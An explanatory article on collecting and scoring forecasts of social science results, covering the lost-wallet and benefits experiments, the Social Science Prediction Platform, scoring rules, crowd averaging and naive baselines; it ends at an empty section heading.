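# Forecasting scientific results before they arrive, and testing experts' forecasts against simple baselines

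## Why ask researchers to predict a result before it is known?

A result forecast is a prediction of a study's outcome, recorded before the forecaster can know that outcome. Economists and psychologists increasingly collect such forecasts, mostly for experiments that test whether an intervention changes people's behavior. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, found 104 papers from 2015 onwards that include them, with more than 41,000 forecasters in all. Once the study is over, anyone can compare the forecasts with the result and with the prediction of a simple rule that uses no theory. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, have so far made only a few such forecasts about their own experiments.

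A study of lost wallets is the best-known example of experts mispredicting a result. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, asked the employee at the counter to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent card cases, so the employee could see the contents: business cards with the owner's email address, a grocery list, a key, and either no money or the local equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, some wallets held $94.15. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

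They also asked 279 academic economists and 299 non-experts to predict the return rates for the United States.

| Money in the wallet | Actual return rate | Economists' mean forecast | Non-experts' mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 69% | 73% |
| $13.45 | 57% | 69% | 65% |
| $94.15 | 66% | 66% | 55% |

On average, the economists expected a little money to make no difference and a lot of money to make people slightly less honest, but the return rate rose by 27 points. They predicted the return rate for the largest amount exactly, but only because their forecasts started too high and fell slightly while the actual rate rose steeply to meet them. Individually, 49% of the economists predicted that returns would fall as the money increased, and 29% predicted that they would rise. The non-experts did worse, with 64% predicting a fall and 18% a rise. The effect also appeared outside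 the United States. In 38 of the 40 countries, employees returned wallets more often when they contained money, and the average return rate rose from 40% to 51%.

The economists had theoretical reasons for their forecast. As Cohn and colleagues point out, a standard model of rational self-interest implies that honesty falls as the reward for dishonesty grows, and models that add some concern for other people imply the same.

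### Why a result looks obvious afterwards

A result is easy to explain once you know it. Cohn and colleagues found that people were more likely to return a lost wallet when it held more money. Their explanation is roughly that keeping a wallet with $94 in it feels like theft, while keeping one with no money feels merely lazy, and most people don't want to see themselves as thieves. A survey gives this some support, since people in three countries said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. The explanation may well be right. But if return rates had fallen as the money increased, "money tempts people" would have sounded at least as convincing, and nobody would have asked for a survey to support it.

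After learning an outcome, people believe that they expected it all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Evan Nesterak's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* (Behavioral Scientist, 2019) retells how the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld illustrated it in his 1949 review of *The American Soldier*, a large body of research on US troops in the Second World War. Lazarsfeld listed several findings, each with a plausible explanation. For example, men from the countryside were in better spirits than men from cities because they were used to hardship, and southerners coped better than northerners with the heat of the South Sea islands. Then he told his readers that all of these findings were false. The city men had been in better spirits, and the southerners had coped no better with the heat. He wrote that readers would have called the true findings obvious too if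 he had given those first.

In *Were those experiment results really so predictable?* (Counts, 2019), the economist Stefano DellaVigna describes the modern version, in which a researcher presents years of work and someone in the audience objects that everybody knew this already. DellaVigna suspects that the same person would usually have said so about the opposite result. A forecast recorded before the result is known can settle the matter, but memory can't, because the bias distorts it.

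### What the forecasts are for

In *Predict science to improve science* (2019), DellaVigna and fellow economists Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt gave three reasons to collect forecasts routinely.

One reason to collect forecasts is to measure how new a result is. Scientists already judge novelty, but they do it after seeing the result. If forecasts are recorded beforehand, a researcher can measure novelty as the gap between the result and what people expected, and test whether that gap is statistically significant. The usual test divides the estimated effect by its standard error, $t = \hat\theta / s$, to check whether the effect differs from zero. Replacing zero with the mean forecast $F$ gives $t = (\hat\theta - F)/s$, which tests whether the effect differs from what the forecasters expected. (Strictly, $F$ comes from a sample of forecasters and has its own error, so the threshold for significance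 should be a little higher.) Evans and colleagues ran both tests on the results they had collected and rejected the forecast mean more often than they rejected zero. By this measure, the papers contain a good deal that forecasters did not expect. A sceptic would naturally object that if forecasters are simply bad at the task, nearly every sound estimate will differ from their forecast, and the test cannot distinguish a surprising result from a poor forecaster.

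Forecasts can also make null results informative. Journals are reluctant to publish studies that find no effect because they consider them dull, but whether a null result is dull depends on what people expected. In *The (Lack of) Anticipatory Effects of the Social Safety Net*, Deshpande and Dizon-Ross (2023) could show what people expected. They studied about 6,000 parents of teenagers who receive Supplemental Security Income, a US cash benefit for people with disabilities and low incomes. At 18 these children face a new assessment under adult rules, and many lose the benefit. The average child in the sample had a 70% chance of losing it, but the average parent thought the chance was 20%. The researchers showed a randomly chosen group of parents a video with their own child's estimated chance of losing the benefit. On simple economic reasoning, a parent who learns that their child will have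 to earn a living should invest more in the child's skills.

The parents' estimates of the risk rose by nearly 20 points. The researchers then offered everyone job training, maths lessons, tutoring and a careers guide for the child. The video made no difference to how many parents accepted. The estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points on a base of 28%, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a rise of more than 1.5 points.

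Deshpande and Dizon-Ross had also described the experiment to 243 economists who specialise in children and education, and 64 of them sent back a forecast. On average, they predicted that the video would raise take-up of the training or the lessons by 14 points, and 97% predicted some increase. The actual change was −1 point, a precise estimate close to zero. Only about a quarter of the economists replied, and those who did may not be typical, but their near unanimity makes it hard to argue that everyone knew the video wouldn't work. A standard economic model, which the researchers fitted to the benefit's rules, also predicted too much, but its forecast was an 11% increase, or roughly 3 points on that base of 28%, compared with the experts' 34% increase.

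The remaining reason in the 2019 article is that forecasts can help researchers choose better designs. Its example is a city that wants more minority applicants for its police force. The research team has a dozen ideas but only enough participants to test three, so it drops the ideas that its better forecasters think hopeless. Forecasts can also help researchers decide how many participants to recruit, since an effect half as large takes about four times as many to detect. McKenzie and Miguel (2025), in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, note that a team whose colleagues all expect its intervention to fail still has time to change it.

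Disagreement among forecasters is a good reason to run an experiment, but agreement is a much weaker reason to skip one. A team that skipped every experiment whose result the experts agreed on would have skipped the benefits study, where 97% of them agreed and were wrong.

The uses also conflict in timing. As Vivalt explains in *Forecasting Research Results*, researchers who want to improve a design need the forecasts before they start, but those who want to show that they did not adjust their analysis to produce a surprising result should not see the forecasts until the analysis is done.

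### Predicting an experiment and predicting a trend

Predicting social science involves at least two tasks. One is forecasting an experiment's treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes to an outcome compared with a control condition. Another is forecasting a trend, such as next year's migration rate or level of prejudice. In an experiment, a recession or a change of government usually affects the treated and control groups alike, so much of its influence drops out when the researcher subtracts one group's outcome from the other's. A trend involves no such subtraction, so the full influence of these events remains in the quantity being forecast.

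McKenzie and Miguel describe a case where understanding people's behavior would not have been enough to predict it. McKenzie and other economists designed three interventions to discourage irregular migration from the Gambia, at a time when the rate per head was the highest in Africa. Then the government changed, European asylum law changed, the pandemic arrived, and migration fell independently of the interventions. The team had collected expert forecasts of the treatment effects, which turned out smaller than predicted, but had not thought to ask how many people would migrate without any intervention. When the team checked later, local experts still believed that number to be much higher than it was. Someone could understand how would-be migrants respond to information or vocational training and still fail to predict the fall, because it had other causes.

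So researchers who predict social trends poorly may still predict experiments well, and success with experiments does not mean they can predict where society is heading.

### Ways of asking, and something to compare with

The simplest way to collect forecasts is a forecasting survey, in which people read a description of a study and give the results they expect. The economists in the wallet study and the benefits study answered surveys. In a forecasting tournament, many people or teams forecast the same quantities, and the organisers score them all by the same rule. The Forecasting Collaborative, a tournament on social trends, took entries from individuals and from teams of any size, and the University of Waterloo's rules for it allowed statistical models as well as intuition and theory. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated result occurs. If a contract that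 pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the traders are in effect giving the result a 60% chance.

None of these methods can show by itself that a forecast is good. An average error of five points is very good for a quantity that swings by forty, but useless for one that never moves by more than two. To judge the error, we need to compare it with the error of a naive baseline, which is a forecast from a simple rule that uses no theory. For a trend, the rule might be "the same as last year" or "the average of the past ten years"; for an experiment, it might be "no effect" or the average effect of similar interventions in the past. If experts can't beat the rule, their knowledge of the subject has not helped them with this task.

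The wallet study shows how such a comparison works and how it can mislead. The economists' three mean forecasts missed by 30, 12 and 0 points, an average of 14. Guessing 50% each time would have missed by 11, 7 and 16 points, an average of about 11, and so beaten the economists. But guessing 70% each time would have missed by an average of 16 and lost to them. Once the results are known, one can nearly always find a simple rule that beats the forecasters or one that loses to them, so the baseline needs to be fixed in advance, like the forecasts. The effect of the money is a fairer test, because any flat guess implies that money has no effect. The true effect was a 27-point rise, so a flat guess misses it by 27 points, while the economists, who expected a 3-point fall, missed it by 30. In the benefits study, a guess of "no effect" would have missed by 1 point, compared with 15 for the experts.

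Two studies are weak evidence, especially when they became well known partly because the experts failed, but the same pattern appears elsewhere. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) bases the conclusion in its title on five studies in which behavioural scientists had forecast the results of experiments.

### A standing place to collect forecasts

Until 2019, researchers who wanted forecasts mostly wrote to colleagues themselves. Vivalt saw a coordination problem, because each team gains by asking as many experts as it can, but experts ignore more requests as they receive more. DellaVigna and Vivalt built the Social Science Prediction Platform partly to spread these requests among experts. They worked with the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences, which promotes open research practices. A trial version went online in October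 2019, and in July 2020 Bogdanoski and Hoeberling announced the full opening in *Announcing the launch of the Social Science Prediction Platform*. The Gambian migration project was among the first three studies open for forecasts.

A researcher who wants to post a study on the Social Science Prediction Platform writes and uploads a short survey, which should take 5 to 15 minutes to answer. In it, the researcher describes the design and asks for a quantity such as the mean effect, often with a range that the forecaster is 90% sure contains it. The researcher chooses who receives the survey: specialists, doctoral students, or anyone with an account. Forecasters do not see one another's answers. The founders preferred this to a market because, according to the platform's explanation, seeing other people's guesses could bias a forecaster's own. The researcher gets the forecasts on a date set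 beforehand, and the forecasters get the results when the study ends. The site records when the forecasts came in and when the researcher first had access to them, so readers don't have to rely on the researcher's word for either.

Deshpande and Dizon-Ross posted their five-minute survey there in February 2022, and it closed in April. Their main experiment had already run the year before, but this didn't compromise the forecasts because the forecasters had no way of knowing the result.

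The platform grew slowly at first, reaching 100 projects in January 2025, according to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Newsletters*. By then it had a paid panel of regular forecasters, so researchers could count on about 50 responses to a new survey. In 2026 the platform's home page listed 150 studies, 76,313 predictions and 442 active forecasters. That is enough data to examine forecasts across many studies instead of relying on single memorable failures. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that forecasters overestimated effects across the first 100 projects, but that their average forecast still helped predict which effects would be large.

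## How are forecasts collected and scored?

A forecasting survey normally has a description of the study, a description of the outcome, and the question itself. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide*, one or two pages are enough to describe the study. They should cover who and how many people take part, how the researchers assign them to groups at random, what each group receives, and when. The survey should also explain how the researchers measure the outcome, because forecasters who do not know this have to guess the measurement as well as the result. The guide also recommends letting forecasters reopen the description while they answer, since many want to.

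Researchers also have to choose how to pose the forecasting question. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) recruited about 9,900 people online to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, earning one point for each pair. The task had 18 versions, whose instructions differed in essentially one paragraph. Some versions offered a bonus for every 100 points, and others tried to motivate people without money, for example by comparing them with their peers. DellaVigna and Pope then asked academics to forecast the average score in each of 15 versions, and 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

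### From reference values to the closing date

A forecaster new to this task can't tell whether 500 points is a good or bad score, so DellaVigna and Pope showed forecasters the average scores in the other three versions. One of these paid no bonus, and the others paid one cent and ten cents per 100 points. In a field experiment, the researcher can give forecasters the mean and spread of the outcome in the control group.

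Showing some results while hiding others takes care. DellaVigna and Pope ran the experiment before the survey but did not look at the full results until the forecasts were in. Until then, a research assistant ran a script and sent them updates on only the sample size and the three reference scores. The survey form can also leak information about the hidden scores. Their slider ran from 1,000 to 2,500 points because they had decided beforehand to set each end at the closest multiple of 500 that was at least 200 points away from every score. Anyone who knew that rule could have worked out that the lowest score was at least 1,200 and the highest at most 2,300.

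The researcher also has to choose units for the forecasts. Percentage points or dollars are easy to picture, but an index built from several questions has no natural unit, and forecasts in different units are hard to compare. The alternative is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the outcome varies from person to person. If half the people in the control group take an HIV test, the SD is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 SD is a change of 5 percentage points.

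In a survey, forecasters give a number for a treatment effect and a probability for a result that either happens or doesn't, such as a successful replication. They type the answer, move a slider or press a button. In all 104 papers that Evans and colleagues collected, individuals gave forecasts, and only seven of the papers also included a prediction market.

A single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so researchers often ask about confidence separately. DellaVigna and Pope asked forecasters how many of their 15 forecasts would fall within 100 points of the truth, which could be checked afterwards. The platform's default question offers five options from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", which are harder to check. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that higher confidence went with lower accuracy, which is a reason to be wary of giving confident answers extra weight.

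Paying forecasters for accuracy gives them a reason to think about their answers. DellaVigna and Pope promised to draw five forecasters at random and pay each of them $1,000 minus 1/200 of their mean squared error. A drawn forecaster who missed every score by 200 points would get $800. They didn't offer a prize to the five most accurate forecasters because it could have encouraged risk-taking. Cautious forecasts rarely win a contest with 200 entrants, and there is no penalty for a wild forecast that fails.

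Simpler schemes can distort answers too. *Forecasting Training Survey* (Barker, Karger and colleagues, 2025) offered a fixed payment for a forecast within set bounds of the result, but paid only forecasters in the 5% picked by lottery. Under such a scheme, forecasters do best by giving the middle of the range they think is most likely to contain the result, which can differ from the average result they expect.

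The survey can close before the experiment begins, partway through, or after the last data arrive but before anyone examines them. Evans and colleagues found that a large fraction of researchers instead collect forecasts after seeing their own findings. The forecasters still don't know the result, but the selection of studies may be biased, because a team that has just found no effect has an extra reason to show that experts expected one. In the data that Evans and colleagues examined, effects cluster more closely around zero where the researchers had not registered their plans before seeing the results. If null results are more likely to be sent to forecasters, experts will look more over-optimistic than they are.

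### How the form changes the forecasts

Before the platform opened, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, tested how much the design of the form affects forecasts. They used three registered reports, which are studies that a journal accepts based on their plans, before the results exist. One studied whether home visits in Mozambique lead families to get tested for HIV. The others studied teacher training for an entrepreneurship course in Rwanda and gifts of cash, assets and nutritional support to poor households in Burkina Faso. The researchers randomly varied four features of the form and collected 772 forecasts from 106 people.

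| Feature of the form | Mean forecast, first version (SD) | Mean forecast, second version (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example before the question: effect of 0.1 or 0.3 SD | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Units: raw units or standard deviations | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Answer: text box or slider | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Slider range: ±0.5 or ±1.0 SD | 0.12 | 0.21 | below 0.01 |

Only the slider's range made a clear difference, with forecasts 75% higher on the wide slider than on the narrow one. The whole distribution shifted, and only one person moved the narrow slider to its maximum of 0.5, so the cap alone doesn't explain the difference. Forecasters may have read the range as a hint about which effects were plausible, or it may have anchored their answers. DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that anyone comparing forecasts across studies should keep the range the same. The other three features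 may have small effects, since a pilot with about 50 people per group could easily miss a difference of 0.04 SD. Typed answers also had a wider spread than slider answers (0.25 against 0.16 SD), so a few extreme entries can matter more.

The pilot recommends 15 to 30 forecasters for similar projects. The 73 people who forecast the effect on HIV testing predicted 0.23 SD on average, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.27. Their individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.18, so the margin would have been about ±0.06 with 30 people and about ±0.09 with 15. That is enough to know roughly what forecasters expect, but the margin doesn't measure whether they are right. A poorly chosen slider could also shift the average by as much as the sampling error does.

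### Scoring a forecast of a number

Suppose someone forecasts $n$ quantities, with forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and results $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The two most common measures are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f_i - y_i| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (f_i - y_i)^2$$

The best forecast depends on how errors are measured. A miss of 10 points counts as much as ten misses of 1 point under absolute error, but as much as a hundred under squared error. Suppose a forecaster thinks a program has a 60% chance of having no effect and a 40% chance of raising employment by 10 points. The median, 0, minimizes the expected absolute error, while the mean, 4 points, minimizes the expected squared error.

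*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated forecasters who didn't know which error measure would be used to score them. One knew the process behind a volatile asset price and forecast its true mean each day, while another always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) because the price was usually low with occasional jumps. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), and could have cut the absolute error to 0.86 by forecasting the median instead. Researchers should therefore either announce the measure in advance or ask explicitly for a mean or a median.

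Correlation measures whether high forecasts go with high results:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 \,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $\bar f$ and $\bar y$ are the average forecast and the average result. Because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spreads, the correlation doesn't depend on the level or scale of the forecasts. Suppose three treatments raise attendance by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a forecaster predicts 10, 20 and 30. The correlation is 1, but the average error is 18 points. Predicting no effect for all three treatments would have given an average error of 2 points.

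Something similar happened in the key-pressing study. DellaVigna and Pope also surveyed workers from the online platform, whose individual forecasts had larger errors than the experts', largely because many workers consistently guessed too low. Yet the workers' average forecast ranked the 15 versions better, with a rank correlation (the same formula applied to ranks) of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the experts. A ranking is enough to pick the best of several treatments, but not to judge whether that treatment is worth its cost.

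### Scoring a probability

For yes-or-no results, let $p_i$ be the forecast probability and let $o_i$ be 1 if the result occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between them:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the result occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time guarantees 0.25. Forecasters score better if they are calibrated, meaning that results they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if they give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to those that fail. If a fifth of all cases succeed, someone who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone choose among the cases.

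The logarithmic score looks only at the probability $p$ that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log score} = -\ln p$$

If an event happens, a forecast that gave it a probability of 70% has a logarithmic score of 0.36, a forecast of 1% scores 4.6, and a forecast of 0% scores infinity. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% for an event that happens both have Brier scores close to 1, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The information gain of a forecast over a baseline is the difference between their logarithmic scores.

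Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and as strictly proper if every other report does worse. (They count higher scores as better, so their signs are reversed.) For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ but reports $q$ expects a score of

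$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the reported probability, and the squared term is smallest when $q = p$, so any exaggeration or hedging makes the expected score worse.

Some sensible-looking rules reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. If the penalty is the distance between the probability and the result, $|q - o|$, someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Reporting 100% instead lowers the expected penalty to 0.30. Under the Brier score, the honest report has the lower expected penalty, at 0.21 compared with 0.30 for reporting 100%.

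*Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) proves that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper if you multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. So a researcher can pay forecasters based on their scores, for example $10 minus ten times the Brier score. This assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment. Someone who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, because a forecast of 50% earns the same payment whatever happens.

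With three or more possible outcomes, and under some technical conditions, the logarithmic score is the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome, according to *Heckerthoughts* (2023). The Brier score for several outcomes also depends on how the forecaster spread probability over the outcomes that didn't happen.

### Why the average beats most forecasters

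Suppose $N$ people forecast the same quantity $y$, and their average forecast is $\bar f$. Each person's error is the sum of their distance from the group and the group's distance from the truth: $f_j - y = (f_j - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$. After squaring and averaging over people, the cross term vanishes because the distances from the average sum to zero. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (f_j - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (f_j - \bar f)^2$$

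The average squared error of individual forecasts equals the squared error of the average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. Because variance can't be negative, the average forecast always does at least as well as individuals do on average, and its advantage grows the more they disagree.

The equation still allows one person to beat the average. Suppose three people forecast effects of 2, 5 and 11 points, which average 6. If the true effect is 7, the average beats all three. If it is 5, the second person is exactly right and the average is off by 1. In both cases the individuals' mean squared error is 15, of which 1 is the squared error of the average forecast and 14 is disagreement.

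The average forecast beats more individuals when they are compared over many questions, because different people get lucky on different questions. In the key-pressing study, 37% of experts beat the average forecast on a typical version of the task, but only 4% beat it over all 15 versions. DellaVigna and Pope also drew smaller groups at random to see how quickly the error fell as groups grew. A single expert missed by 169 points on average, while the average forecast of five experts missed by 114, that of twenty by 99, and that of all 208 by 93.

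The improvement levels off because averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. If forecasters share a bias $b$ and their remaining errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the average is $b^2 + \sigma^2/N$. Adding people reduces only the second term, so 279 economists could still overestimate the return rate of empty wallets by an average of 30 points. To correct a shared tendency to exaggerate, DellaVigna and Vivalt combine averaging with shrinkage, which moves the forecast towards zero or a typical past effect.

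### Errors in a trend and the naive baselines

An error of three points can't be compared directly with an error of three dollars. Hyndman and Koehler proposed a solution for trends in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006): the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the forecaster's average error by the average one-step change in the past data. With $m$ past values and $h$ forecasts,

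$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=m+1}^{m+h} |y_t - f_t|}{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

Suppose the past values of a series are 50, 52, 51 and 53. The changes between them are 2, 1 and 2 in size, or 1.67 on average. If the next three forecasts miss by 3, 2 and 5, the average error is 3.33 and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is $3.33 / 1.67 = 2.0$. This means the average forecast error was twice the average change from one past value to the next.

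A MASE above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that repeating the last value would have done better, because the denominator comes from past data and the values may change more in the future. Suppose the next three values are 56, 58 and 60, and the forecaster predicted 53, 56 and 55, which gives the errors above. Repeating the last value, 53, would have missed by 3, 5 and 7, for a MASE of 3.0, which is worse than the forecaster's. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) gives the same warning about its own scores, because its past data came from before the pandemic and its forecasts covered the pandemic's first year.

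A fairer test sets naive baselines to work on the same future values. The Forecasting Collaborative used three, which in their simplest form are:

- The historical mean, which forecasts the average of all past values.
- The random walk, which forecasts the last observed value, on the assumption that the next change is as likely to go up as down.
- The linear trend, which fits a straight line to the past values and extends it.

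The skill score then compares the forecaster with the baseline:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's error}}{\text{baseline's error}}$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse scores below 0. In the example, the forecaster's average error is 3.33.

| Baseline | Its forecasts | Its average error | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
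| Historical mean | 51.5, 51.5, 51.5 | 6.5 | 0.49 |
| Random walk | 53, 53, 53 | 5.0 | 0.33 |
| Linear trend | 53.5, 54.3, 55.1 | 3.7 | 0.10 |

The same forecasts look impressive when compared with the historical mean but barely useful when compared with a straight line. Instead of a skill score, the Forecasting Collaborative reports the baseline's error divided by the forecaster's. A ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a skill score of 0.33.

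For yes-or-no results, the natural baseline is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in similar cases. If 20% of similar projects succeed, always forecasting 20% has an expected Brier score of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. A forecaster who scores 0.20 has a skill of 0.20 relative to always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, but a skill of −0.25 relative to the base rate. The base rate has to come from earlier cases because the new cases' success rate isn't known when forecasts are due.

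Researchers need to choose the accuracy measure and the baseline beforehand. The Center for Open Science's template for registering a theory's predictions in advance requires them to specify how they will measure accuracy and, if they use several measures, to pick a primary one. Naming a baseline is optional, and the suggested ones include a rival theory, a 50–50 guess and the forecasts of AI models.

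## How accurately do researchers predict the results of experiments?

On average, researchers overestimate how well interventions work. Their forecasts can still be useful, because the interventions they expect to work best often do work better than the others.

### Predicting how hard people will work

DellaVigna and Pope invited 314 academic experts to predict the results of the key-pressing experiment, and 208 of them forecast the average score in all 15 hidden versions of the task. The correlation between the experts' average forecasts and the actual average scores was 0.77, so a straight line fitted to the forecasts would account for 59% of the variance in those scores (0.77 squared). About 550 people did each version, so chance differences between the groups were small.

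Fifteen versions is a small sample, though. If we treat them as a random draw from all the ways to motivate people to press keys, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.43 to 0.92. Also, some versions paid a bonus and others used only words, so a forecaster who expected money to work better than encouragement would have predicted part of the pattern.

Much of the accuracy came from averaging, since the average forecast beat 96% of the experts. Few researchers can survey 200 colleagues, so it would help to know whom to ask. But DellaVigna and Pope found that citations, academic rank, field and experience with the setting did not improve accuracy.

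They gave the same task to PhD students and to three groups of non-experts: undergraduates, MBA students and online workers. The experts' forecasts had smaller errors than the non-experts', but the experts were no better at ranking the treatments, and the online workers' average forecast ranked them better.

Effort, confidence and accuracy on other versions of the task did help to predict who would be accurate, especially among the non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope used these measures to pick out non-expert superforecasters, people whose forecasts are reliably more accurate than others'. This group beat the experts on forecasts that had not been used to select it, a necessary check because some of the best scorers in any large group are merely lucky. The forecasters had not expected these patterns, so people's intuitions about who forecasts well may not be much use either.

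### One hundred projects

The key-pressing study involved one unusual task, so it's hard to know how far its lessons extend. DellaVigna and Vivalt used much broader data, covering all 100 projects that researchers posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts about them. Vivalt (2025) counted 1,482 key questions, the ones that each project's researchers had marked as most important, or about 36 forecasts per question. Results were available for 66 projects. Those projects account for about 34,000 of the forecasts, according to *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which invited the platform's users to predict the paper's own findings.

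Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect. Forecasts that are consistently too high can still rank the treatments correctly.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* found the same optimism among behavioral scientists, who overestimated the effectiveness of interventions, the influence of psychological phenomena such as time discounting (valuing a reward less because it comes later), and the share of published psychology findings that would replicate. So the bias isn't limited to people predicting whether a favorite program will work.

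DellaVigna and Vivalt revised their paper in April 2026. In the original abstract, they reported that academics had "slightly higher accuracy" than non-academics, while in the revised one they say only that academics' accuracy is higher. The gap may have grown in the new analysis, or they may have just shortened the sentence. They also added a method for correcting the forecasts and using them to design experiments. The findings on optimism, expertise and confidence stayed the same.

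### Expertise, confidence and track records

According to DellaVigna and Vivalt, expertise in a study's field did not increase accuracy, which agrees with the key-pressing study. But not everyone can forecast experiments well. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of an education policy experiment with 3,133 participants. The households predicted both the average outcomes and the treatment effects far less accurately than the economists did.

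Some general training seems to help forecasters a lot, while specializing in the right field seems to add little. This may be because forecasters mostly need to know how large effects usually are and how people usually answer survey questions, which economists learn whatever they study. Specialists know more about how a program is supposed to work, but that may also make them more hopeful about it.

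A trial in biology shows why it matters whether we judge experts on levels or on effects. Researchers randomly assigned novices to do laboratory tasks with the internet alone or with the internet and a large language model (LLM). In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared what different groups had predicted. These were the median forecasts of the success rates:

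| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and LLM | Difference between the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |

The superforecasters were much closer to the actual success rates, and the biosecurity experts fell between the two groups. But the superforecasters also overestimated how much the model would help. Their medians differ by 8 points and the virologists' by 10, so most of the superforecasters' advantage came from knowing how rarely novices succeed. (A difference between medians isn't quite the same as the median predicted difference, and the groups were small.)

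A weakness of all these comparisons is that specialists and generalists differ in more than their knowledge of the field. Specialists who answer surveys may be busier or have a stake in the result. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) describes a randomized trial designed to isolate the effect of knowing the subject.

Confidence was worse than useless on the platform, where more confident forecasters were less accurate. As Vivalt points out, most earlier work found the opposite. Because the platform follows the same people from study to study, DellaVigna and Vivalt could trace the result to a group of overconfident forecasters. That leaves open whether a person's confidence carries information about their own forecasts. Suppose Ann is always very sure of herself and Ben never is:

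| Forecast | Confidence (1 to 5) | Error (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, study 1 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Ann, study 2 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Ben, study 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Ben, study 2 | 1 | 0.14 |

Ann and Ben are each more accurate when they feel more confident, but across all four forecasts together, higher confidence goes with larger errors. If real forecasters resemble them, a researcher should ignore that Ann is surer than Ben but could still pay attention when Ann is less sure than usual.

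Past accuracy is a better guide. DellaVigna and Vivalt found a substantial correlation between people's accuracy in one study and in another, and identified a group of superforecasters. How many studies it takes to spot them depends on that correlation. If accuracy in any two studies has a correlation of $\rho$, the share of the variance in people's average scores over $k$ studies that reflects lasting differences between them, and not luck, is

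$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the share is 30% after one study, 68% after five and 81% after ten. A single good result is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, even when skill is real.

Practice alone doesn't seem to make forecasters more accurate. The platform's panel of regular forecasters was more accurate than other users, but repeat forecasters in general were not. The organizers select and pay the panel's members. In September, DellaVigna (2025) shared an offer of $400 a year for new members, plus a $300 bonus for high accuracy. The panel's advantage could come from the selection, the money or the motivation of people who apply, and the comparison can't separate these.

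### Shrinking an optimistic forecast

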